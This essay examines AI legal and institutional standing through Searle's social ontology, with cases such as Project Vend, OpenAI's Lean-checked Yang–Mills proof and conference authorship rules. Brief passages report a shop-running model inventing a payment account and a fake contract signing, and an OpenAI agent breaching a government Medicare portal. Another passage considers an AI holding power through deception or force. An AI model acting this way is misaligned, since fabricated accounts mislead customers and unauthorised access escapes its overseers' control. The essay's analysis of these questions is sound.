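The philosopher John Searle tried to explain where signatures, banknotes and presidents get their power. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, he points out that a pocketknife works because of its physical structure, but a twenty-euro note works only because people accept it as money. He calls the note's function a *status function*, meaning one that a person or thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status.

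Status functions usually follow the rule "X counts as Y in context C." For example, ink marks on a page (X) count as a signature (Y) under a country's contract law (C). People can also apply the rule to its own results. In Searle's example, certain noises count as an English sentence, the sentence counts as a promise, the promise counts as a contract, and the contract counts as getting married.

A status brings rights, duties and permissions, which Searle calls *deontic powers*. *Legal Facts and Dependence on Representations* gives the example of Swedish citizenship, which carries the right to vote in Swedish elections. A foreigner can't vote for Sweden's parliament, however well they understand Swedish politics.

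Searle also separates statements, which are true or false depending on how things are, from *declarations*, which make something true. "Socrates is bald" is true only if he is bald, whereas saying "The meeting is adjourned" ends the meeting, provided that the right person says it. A jury's guilty verdict likewise makes the defendant a convicted man, even if the evidence misled the jury. An AI system that had reconstructed the crime perfectly would know more about it than the jury, but it couldn't convict anyone.

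A diagnosis is partly a statement of fact, such as that a patient has pneumonia, and a program can get that right. But it is also partly a declaration. In a hospital, it may allow a pharmacist to release a drug and oblige an insurer to pay, and it has those effects only if it comes from somebody with the authority to make it, which skill alone doesn't provide.

The rule has exceptions. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, a published exchange with Searle, the philosopher Barry Smith says he thinks a blip on a bank's computer disk only represents money, and suggests trying to buy something with the blip as a test. Searle later agreed that a bank holds only a representation of its customers' money. He added that people create a corporation simply by declaring that it exists, not by giving a new status to a building or a group of people.

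So an AI system's lack of a body doesn't rule out its having a status. Smith's point also means that changing a record isn't the same as changing what it represents. A hacker who adds a zero to his bank balance may spend the money, but it was never his, and the bank can take it back.

### Where AI systems stand now

Standing has several parts, and a person can have some without the others. *Legal capacity* is the ability to own things, make contracts and answer for them in court. *Credentials* are formal permissions such as a medical license, and *credibility* is other people's willingness to believe what a person says. *Access* to data, money and premises often follows from these, but a thief with a copied keycard can get access without them. A surgeon who loses her license can still sign a lease, and her old patients may still trust her opinion, but the hospital will cancel her keycard.

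US law generally treats an AI system as a tool of whoever uses it, and a 2024 Utah law bars the state's government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person. Software can still form contracts. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract formed by an "electronic agent" can be valid as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows two such programs to make a contract that no human has read. The people or companies using the programs are still the parties to the contract.

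Those people and companies also take the blame for an AI's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars.

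#### Inventors and licensed professionals

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for patents in several countries and named his AI system DABUS as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that only a natural person can be an inventor. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) therefore tells patent examiners to reject the claims in any application that lists an AI system as an inventor. It compares even sophisticated AI to laboratory equipment. South Africa, which doesn't examine the substance of applications, granted Thaler a patent in 2021. DABUS thus counted as an inventor in South Africa but not in the United States, although its abilities were the same.

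Under the American rule, an inventor must have formed "a specific, settled idea" of the solution, and a general goal isn't enough. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system for a coating that keeps steel from rusting in seawater, and it returns a formula that works. She supplied only the goal. Under the guidance, inventors may use ideas from other sources, but they must have conceived the invention themselves. If reading and understanding the formula doesn't count as conceiving it, no eligible person invented the coating.

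In practice, the patent office presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) say the guidance relies on the same court decisions as the 2024 version it replaced, and mainly encourages examiners to be more flexible. The engineer would probably get her patent, though a competitor might challenge it later.

Governments can also give an AI system part of a professional's authority. In January 2026, Utah's Department of Commerce announced a pilot in which a system from Doctronic is allowed to renew some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors, pharmacists and patients in the pilot have to accept these renewals as real. Better medical knowledge could not have achieved this without the state's permission.

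#### An AI shopkeeper

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the company Andon Labs gave an agent access to money and premises by having a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

The shop lost money, mostly through the model's bad judgment. Customers talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It also made stranger mistakes about its own position. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and it later claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*.

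In a second phase, newer models ran the business with fewer losses. But they were ready to agree on a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until somebody pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. If the deal had gone through, the company would have been responsible for it.

Most of these failures came from limited ability, and better models have already reduced them. The shop never had to find a landlord, open a bank account or persuade a supplier that it was a real business, because two companies had taken care of this. The trials therefore provide little evidence of how an agent would manage without a company behind it.

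### The Yang–Mills proof

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used such theories for decades without a proof that this one is mathematically well defined in four-dimensional spacetime. Proving this is half of a Millennium Prize Problem. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had done so and that a computer had checked the proof in the language Lean. The other half, the "mass gap," was still open in late November.

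OpenAI gave the material to five outside experts before making it public. David Gross, who chaired the group, had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and Arthur Jaffe had helped write the official description of the prize problem. The other members were Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

Five experts still had work to do after a computer had checked every step of the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the Lean language, explains that Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims.

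The post gives two lines of Lean code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. But the statement in the code is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so no proof of it could pass. A formal statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. If somebody meant to show that a number is prime but wrote only that it is odd, a computer could approve a proof of the wrong claim.

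With larger results, the statement itself can be hard to read. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Understanding the code's statement of the theorem means reading around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest ones. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers. For around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

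Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported on November 3 that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the code matched the standard ones. Meanwhile, other researchers wanted to see the proof. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reports that the written version was 1,147 pages long. The committee released the Lean version on November 10, after what Lausson describes as weeks of frustration among mathematicians.

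The experts accepted the proof, but the check had been worth doing. In a statement on November 25, Douglas and colleagues explain that OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. They also complain that OpenAI's material doesn't properly credit the earlier work the construction rests on, a fault that Lean can't detect. The mathematician Olga Holtz had already said of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof that verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit" (quoted in Torres 2026, *No. 025*).

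The committee's own standing was also in question. OpenAI had approached its members, and for about a month they decided how much of an important proof everyone else could read. They defend a short delay but concede that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it, and they would like a professional society to host the discussion. In the meantime, they have stopped holding material back. On November 25, they released everything else OpenAI had sent them and marked each item as unassessed.

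An AI system could probably have written the stronger tests. Convincing physicists that they were the right tests would have been harder for OpenAI's own system, because physicists would have had the same reason to doubt the tests as the original theorem. A careful outsider can now download the code and judge it without relying on the committee, but few people have the expertise, and the rest will still want to know what Gross and Jaffe think.

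OpenAI had used this route before. In May 2026, one of its models disproved a famous geometry conjecture related to a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that prominent mathematicians verified the result in a companion paper.

### What STOC asks of its authors

AI can also give people results they don't understand. The organizers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, worry that people who submit such results won't be able to answer basic questions about their own papers. STOC expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions for its 2027 meeting, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. Its public list shows 1,665, even though the conference had adopted new rules partly to limit submissions.

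STOC requires every listed author to be human and makes authors responsible for their papers' contents. Nobody can be an author on more than five submissions. The papers are public and carry their authors' names so that people are accountable for their work. Authors may use AI as much as they like in their research and writing, but they must disclose any substantial use. Reviewers may also use AI, as long as they make the judgments themselves.

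Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the work. AI can help prepare the slides but can't give the talk. According to STOC's instructions, a reviewer may reject a paper just because the talk is poor, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos would take nearly 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members, but the rules don't require anyone to watch them.

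These rules limit how many papers each person has standing to submit, so a company whose agents had proved a thousand good theorems would need at least 200 people to submit them all. Each paper would also need someone who understood it well enough to explain it on camera. The company could prove more theorems by adding computing power, but it would still need more people to submit them. The video is imperfect evidence of understanding, since an AI system could coach the author through the talk, but explaining a proof for half an hour probably does require some understanding.

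FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has reached a similar position by relaxing a ban. It prohibited AI-generated text in papers for 2026. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announce in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors may now use such text if they disclose it and take full responsibility, but that AI systems still can't be authors.

Both conferences have made human members necessary, but only for publishing there. The STOC committee calls its rules experiments and could change them next year. A company can also post a proof online with its Lean code, as OpenAI did with hundreds of proofs. The company would then miss the conference's selection and the audience that comes with it, which may matter a good deal when more proofs appear than anyone can read.

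### AI developers need permission too

A company that lends its standing to an AI system can lose some of that standing. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

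The models were as capable on June 13 as they had been on June 11, but for 19 days Anthropic couldn't offer them to its customers. In Searle's terms, the context had changed. The same thing could happen to a fully automated lab, which would still need export licenses, electricity contracts and permission to build.

But standing is negotiable, since Anthropic got its models back less than three weeks after the order. A company with lawyers, customers and government contacts is much better placed to get such a decision reversed than an AI system acting alone would be.

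### Whether AI needs standing of its own

For most purposes, AI can use the standing and access of people and companies. It can sign contracts in a company's name, appear in patents and papers as a tool, and rely on well-known mathematicians to vouch for its proofs. This need not slow it down much, because the law on electronic contracts doesn't require a person to read each one. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing US law might let someone set up a company, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. Many states would dissolve such a company after a few months, so this is more a possible loophole than an established practice.

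Whoever lends standing to an AI system can withdraw it, and usually pays for the system's mistakes, as Air Canada did. Companies therefore have a reason to supervise their agents or limit what they can sign. This may restrict an AI system, but it helps everybody who deals with one, since a person who loses money needs someone to sue. An AI system with legal personhood but no property could not pay them damages.

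Machine-checked proof removes part of the need for credibility. Mathematicians don't have to trust the agents that found a proof if they can run the code and read the statement. Xena reports that OpenAI had to retract three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. The check still requires some trust in Lean, which recently had a bug in the part that decides whether a proof is valid. It may also require access to a powerful computer. When Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's author to look at 13 million lines of code. His own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the result until Anthropic lent him a computer with 500 gigabytes of memory.

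Few other kinds of work have an automatic checker like Lean. No program can confirm that a new drug is safe or that a company's accounts are honest just by reading the report, because somebody has to trust the people or instruments that collected the data.

An AI system can also act without permission, as an OpenAI agent did in June 2026 when it breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. Whether this works depends on the system's goal. Stolen data is as informative as data obtained legally, and a deleted file is gone whoever deleted it. But a forged signature transfers a house only as long as the registry and the courts accept it, and a fake license works only until the hospital checks it.

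An actor can therefore be effective or legitimate without being both. OpenAI's mathematics has been effective, since many of its proofs are correct. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objects that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work. It adds that OpenAI claimed legitimacy from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence but ignored that group's position that AI companies shouldn't test advanced problems on internal models. These complaints would be just as strong if every proof were perfect. Most mathematicians may not share them, though according to Torres, 25 Fields Medal winners have signed a declaration that AI companies' approach is badly out of line with the goals of mathematics.

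Searle argues that political power also depends on acceptance, even in a dictatorship. Dictators look all-powerful from outside, but they have to guard constantly against being overthrown, whereas people in a healthy political system hardly notice that they are accepting anyone's authority. An AI system that relied on deception or force would have to keep up the same constant guard. This could seriously handicap a system about as capable as the people opposing it. It would protect people less well against a much more capable system, since acceptance only reduces the effort of holding power, and a strong enough actor might be able to sustain the extra effort.

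Such a system might not need force to gain standing, because people can grant it without passing a law or even meaning to. Searle imagines a group that keeps putting off its decisions until Sally arrives. Nobody has appointed her, but the group has made her its boss by treating her as one. A research team that won't start an experiment until it has asked the model is doing much the same, even if the model has no formal authority.

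## Whether advanced AI can absorb the institution

A research team that waits for a model's opinion before every experiment still has people in all its jobs. *Absorption* goes further. An AI system takes over the roles, artifacts and procedures of a human institution until it can do the institution's work with few people or none. The argument that this is possible builds on Hutchins's findings, although he didn't draw the conclusion himself:

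1. An institution's competence lies in its roles, artifacts and procedures.
2. These work the same way whoever fills the roles.
3. AI systems can fill the roles and maintain the artifacts and procedures.
4. So an institution made up entirely of AI systems can have the same competence.

Even if this argument is right, organization may still be needed. The argument counts only against the need for human members, and it doesn't cover the authority to act, since an all-AI bank might judge loans perfectly and have no license to make them.

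Hutchins's evidence supports a weaker version of the opening premise, that competence lies *largely* in roles, artifacts and procedures. Hospitals that adopted much the same surgical checklist got very different results, so some of the competence must have been in the staff or in how they used the list. AI would have to supply that part as well.

### From collective superintelligence to automated firms

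The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes something close to an absorbed institution in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a *collective superintelligence* as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that corporations are a weak version of this, but they fall far short of Bostrom's definition.

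*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, lists some advantages that digital members would have over people. Their owner could duplicate them at will, the duplicates could have the same goals, and some kinds could share memories. The summary also illustrates how an organization stores its thinking. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, the company responds no faster than a single employee can. The company did its thinking months or years earlier, when it worked out the procedures and incentives that put that employee there.

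In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson explored an economy whose workers are emulations, computer copies of particular people's brains. An employer who copied a good engineer would get everything she had learned through practice, including things she could not explain.

*What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) applies similar ideas to the descendants of today's language models. Companies now have to find and train each employee, and they can't copy a team that works well together. An AI firm could copy such a team and put it to work on a thousand projects. Patel imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive. These copies would pass on what they learned to a central model. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why outstanding corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answers that they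 are made up of people, who can't be copied. AI firms wouldn't have this limitation, so Patel expects them to improve much faster than human firms.

Patel is only 25 percent sure that this roughly describes how such firms would work. His least convincing claim is that the copies would have "approximately no miscommunication, ever again." Copies of one model already overwrite each other's files when nobody assigns their tasks, though better models and tools may prevent this. Patel himself mentions a reason not to share everything, which is that agents who have to put their knowledge into a limited number of words must first work out what is important.

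### A group inside one model

An AI institution might not need separate agents. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a single fast mind could do whatever a comparable group can, because it could work through each member's part in turn without having to communicate with others. A group might still have the advantage if its members know different things, but a fast mind could also try different approaches at different times.

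Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that some models already work a little like this. They tested each of six models on 8,262 problems in subjects such as logic, mathematics and science. Four were ordinary language models, and two, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were *reasoning models*, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The researchers then used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four conversational behaviors in the reasoning: asking and answering questions, shifting to a different point of view, setting views against each other, and reconciling them.

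The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same origins. R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely to contain more than one question with its answer, and 21.3 points more likely to contain more than one shift of view. These figures account for the greater length of R1's reasoning. In a task to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire," the judge found seven voices in R1's reasoning and only one in V3's. One of R1's voices proposed new wordings, and another objected when a wording added an idea that wasn't in the original.

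To test whether conversation helps, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, while it solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening a pattern of activity that tends to accompany words like "Oh!" in conversation raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent.

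The "Oh!" pattern clearly matters, but conversation in general may matter much less. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational patterns resulted in accuracy only about four points higher than strengthening random patterns of other kinds. Strengthening the "Oh!" pattern also led the model to check its results about six more times per puzzle. A person working alone would probably solve more puzzles too if something kept prompting them to check.

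The researchers also trained small models with 3 billion weights on the same kind of puzzle. They rewarded one model only for correct answers in the right format. As its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 percent, it began to write more questions and conflicting views. They first trained other models on 500 worked solutions, written either as dialogues between two to four characters or as monologues. After 40 steps of further training, a Qwen model trained on dialogues solved 38 percent of the puzzles, and one trained on monologues solved 28 percent. For Llama models, the figures were 40 and 18 percent after 150 steps.

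These results may exaggerate the value of dialogue. In the researchers' sample dialogue, the characters make a false start, notice it and try again, whereas the sample monologue goes straight to the answer and then verifies it. The dialogues could have helped by training the models to recover from mistakes. Monologues with false starts would have been a fairer comparison. The Qwen model trained on neither kind of text also caught up eventually.

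The number of voices found depends on what an AI judge counts as a voice. For the four conversational behaviors, the judge's agreement with a human rater ranged from 0.63 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82 percent of the text to the right speaker in debates with two speakers and 69 percent in debates with four. Because all of these debates had several speakers, the test can't show how many voices the judge would find in a diary entry by one person weighing a decision.

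Kim and colleagues leave open whether the models simulate a group or a single mind talking to itself. Whether AI can absorb the institution depends more on whether the voices catch mistakes that one voice would miss. They all come from the same weights, so they probably share many blind spots. In the Hanabi experiment, much longer reasoning did not make the copies of Claude Opus 5.5 any more independent. An internal debate may replace a colleague who asks for the sums to be rechecked, but not easily one who knows something the model doesn't.

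### An AI in a colleague's place

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026; first appeared in 2025) tested whether AI could do a colleague's job at Procter & Gamble, where new products usually begin with a small team from the research and commercial departments. In 2024, 791 employees spent a day developing ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair with one person from each department, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Expert raters scored the proposals without knowing how each had been produced.

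| Working arrangement | Quality compared with one person without AI | Proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | – | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | +6.3% | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +9.6% | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | +10.2% | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. AI also seems to have supplied some of the missing colleague's knowledge. Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical ideas, and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, the two groups' ideas were about equally technical. This fairly directly supports the premise that a role can work the same way regardless of who or what fills it.

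The human pairs were not very strong competition, however, because they were randomly matched, worked together by video for one day, and had little time to learn what their partner knew. The experiment also did not test GPT-4 alone. The tool wrote more than three-quarters of the sentences in many of the proposals, so it is hard to tell how much the person contributed. Pairs with AI produced the largest share of top proposals, which suggests that a human colleague still added something, but their lead over pairs without AI could be due to chance.

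The AI users were worse at choosing among their own ideas. Everyone had to write five ideas and pick one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for people who used AI and 20 percent for a random choice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that a human partner raises objections, whereas the tool tended to approve of whatever its users wrote. The AI users still ended up with better ideas, because all five of theirs were better. A company that looked only at the final proposals would see an improvement and miss that its staff had become worse at choosing. The study used GPT-4, which is far behind today's models, and a company could also tell a newer model to argue with its users.

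### The case for mixed institutions

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect people and AI systems to keep working in the same institutions. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand what those accounts did for the economy, but the system worked anyway. They think the next leap will come from billions of people and even more AI agents working together in constantly changing groups.

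The essay relies on the study of reasoning models, which Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on. The essay states that conversational structure "causally accounts for" those models' greater accuracy, which is a stronger claim than the experiments with the "Oh!" pattern and the small models can establish.

Much of the essay supports the case for absorption. Evans and colleagues write that a courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined positions, regardless of who fills them. They want people to remain because no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. That is a good reason to divide power among several independent parties, but it doesn't show that any of them must be human. They even propose that an AI system in the judicial branch could evaluate one in the executive branch. People may have other good reasons to insist on a place in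 government, but these are about who should rule rather than what an institution needs to be competent.

The courtroom also shows a gap in the absorption argument. A court can replace any one judge or lawyer and carry on much as before. But if a single model acted as judge, prosecutor, defense lawyer and all twelve jurors, the trial would lose most of its value, even if the model played each part well, because copies of one model tend to overlook the same things. So the premise that it doesn't matter who fills the roles holds only if the people or systems in them differ enough from each other. An all-AI institution could try to meet this condition by using models with different training.

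*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, including causal reasoning, a connection between symbols and the world, and the ability to take part in institutions. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, says that none of them reduces to the others, so solving one doesn't solve the rest. Institutions use current AI systems as tools, whereas a judge's decisions become precedents that change the law for later judges.

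Bakshi's reasoning draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that sciences like economics don't reduce to physics because the things they study can take indefinitely many physical forms. A payment can be a coin, a check or a change in a bank's records. But if institutions can also take many forms, a group of AI agents might be one of them. The argument therefore supports the need for organization, since a smarter model doesn't come with an institution, but it gives little support to the need for human members. Bakshi leaves open whether groups of agents could meet the requirement, and acknowledges that human intelligence is the only example anyone can study. Agents have already done more than a tool would by founding a journal with its own editor and referees.

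### Skills nobody has written down

AI systems can most easily take over roles and procedures that somebody has described, but a description can leave out a lot. In the early 1970s, the sociologist of science Harry Collins interviewed scientists who were trying to build a new type of gas laser. He found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone. The successful builders had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser, though such contact didn't guarantee success.

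Collins later gave several reasons why a skill may be unwritten. Sometimes people could describe it but haven't bothered to, or don't realize that others need to know. Some skills depend on the human body, like balancing on a bicycle. Others come from living in a society, like knowing how much room to leave a stranger on the sidewalk.

An AI system could learn many of the undescribed skills by asking questions or watching recordings. Bodily skills matter less in work that people do on computers, and a robot might achieve the same result in its own way. Social skills are harder to learn once and for all because customs change. A system that needed them would have to stay in touch with people, but it could do that by serving them as customers, without employing any.

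Every laboratory Collins studied had to acquire the skill for itself, but once one AI agent had learned it, the developer could copy it to every other laboratory. This is why Patel can imagine a million engineers with their "tacit knowledge intact." Someone still has to train the first agent, however. Hanson's emulations would inherit such skills from a person's brain, whereas a language model starts with what people have recorded. If a skill takes 500 attempts to learn and each attempt takes a day, the first agent needs more than 16 months, unless it can practice in several places at once. Later agents can then be copied from it. Unwritten skill is therefore more likely to delay AI's absorption of the institution than to prevent it, and the delay will be longest where practice is slow, expensive or dangerous.

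AI institutions might also be better than human ones at keeping such skills. Bakshi cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's cases of small, isolated populations that lost technologies after the social networks for passing on complex skills broke down. A company can store an old model's weights indefinitely and run the model again, but it would still have to notice that the new model had lost a skill.

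### Procedures that work for unknown reasons

Sometimes nobody knows why a procedure works, so nobody can write the reason down. Scientists who copied the layout of one of Collins's working lasers kept a wire short without realizing that its length mattered. If they had rearranged the parts more neatly, the laser might have stopped working.

The Palau's crew had a similar unplanned safeguard, because the sailors who checked bearings had once taken bearings themselves. A company that used the Navy's manuals to automate the bridge would probably assign an agent to each job and leave out that experience. Similarly, Procter & Gamble's official reason for pairing people from different departments was to combine their knowledge, and it took an experiment to suggest that they also helped each other reject weaker ideas.

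The economist Tyler Cowen worries about this on a much larger scale in *Human life in a post AGI world talk*. He expects that people will have to rebuild their institutions in a world with very capable AI, and asks whether anyone today could rebuild the United Kingdom as well as the people who first built it.

An AI institution could avoid some of this risk by copying a procedure exactly, even if nobody understood it. But exact copying would often waste AI's advantages. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that a person can't easily be separated into cognitive modules, which limits how human organizations can be designed. AI roles could be much smaller or larger than human jobs, so an automated firm would have good reasons to redraw the roles it inherited. Whenever it did, it might remove a safeguard that no document mentions.

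Experimenting is a better protection. Nobody could have run a hundred copies of the Palau, but a firm might run a hundred copies of a department with a procedure and a hundred without it. If each copy handled 1,000 separate cases, a rise in errors from 4.0 to 4.5 percent would stand out clearly from chance. But the firm would find only the effects it measured, and a procedure that prevents one disaster in every million cases would look useless, because 100,000 cases without it would most likely include no disaster.

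### Correction by outsiders

An institution stays competent partly because of checks from outside it. The rent office depended on the claimant to notice that a clerk had recorded the wrong number of children, and outside physicists found that OpenAI's formal Yang–Mills theorem was slightly too weak. Patel, again drawing on Branwen, makes the same point about firms. Planning inside a company can be more efficient than a market in the short run, but the plans drift from reality unless something slower and less biased corrects them. Profits and losses do this now, and Patel expects them to continue doing so after firms automate. He therefore doubts that a single firm must end up running the whole economy.

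Many of these outside checks don't require people. An experiment can refute an AI chemist's prediction, and a rival firm with a different model can expose a bad product by selling a better one. People are needed to check claims about what people want. An automated company could have its model answer a survey as customers would, but if the model misjudged their tastes when it designed a detergent, it would probably misjudge them again in the survey. Actual sales would reveal the mistake, so the company needs human customers, though not necessarily human members.

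Making decisions faster may weaken the correction a firm gets from its sales results. If a human firm makes 100 important decisions between quarterly sales reports and an automated firm makes 10,000, the automated firm has to use each report to find the mistakes among a hundred times as many decisions. It could run more market tests, but customers would still take weeks to use up a bottle of detergent and decide whether to buy another.

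Outsiders also have to understand enough to object. Patel expects a severe problem when an AI chief executive knows everything about the company and its shareholders know roughly nothing. Evans and colleagues doubt that regulators with spreadsheets could detect collusion between AI-assisted traders, and want governments to have their own AI systems. If the governments' systems came from the same developer as the traders', they might have the same blind spots.

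Human boards of directors are another possible check. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, the first corporations without human workers appear in 2032 and do rather badly. AI later takes over management at many companies, but their boards remain human. If this happens, directors will need a way to learn of bad decisions that doesn't depend on the AI managers they supervise.
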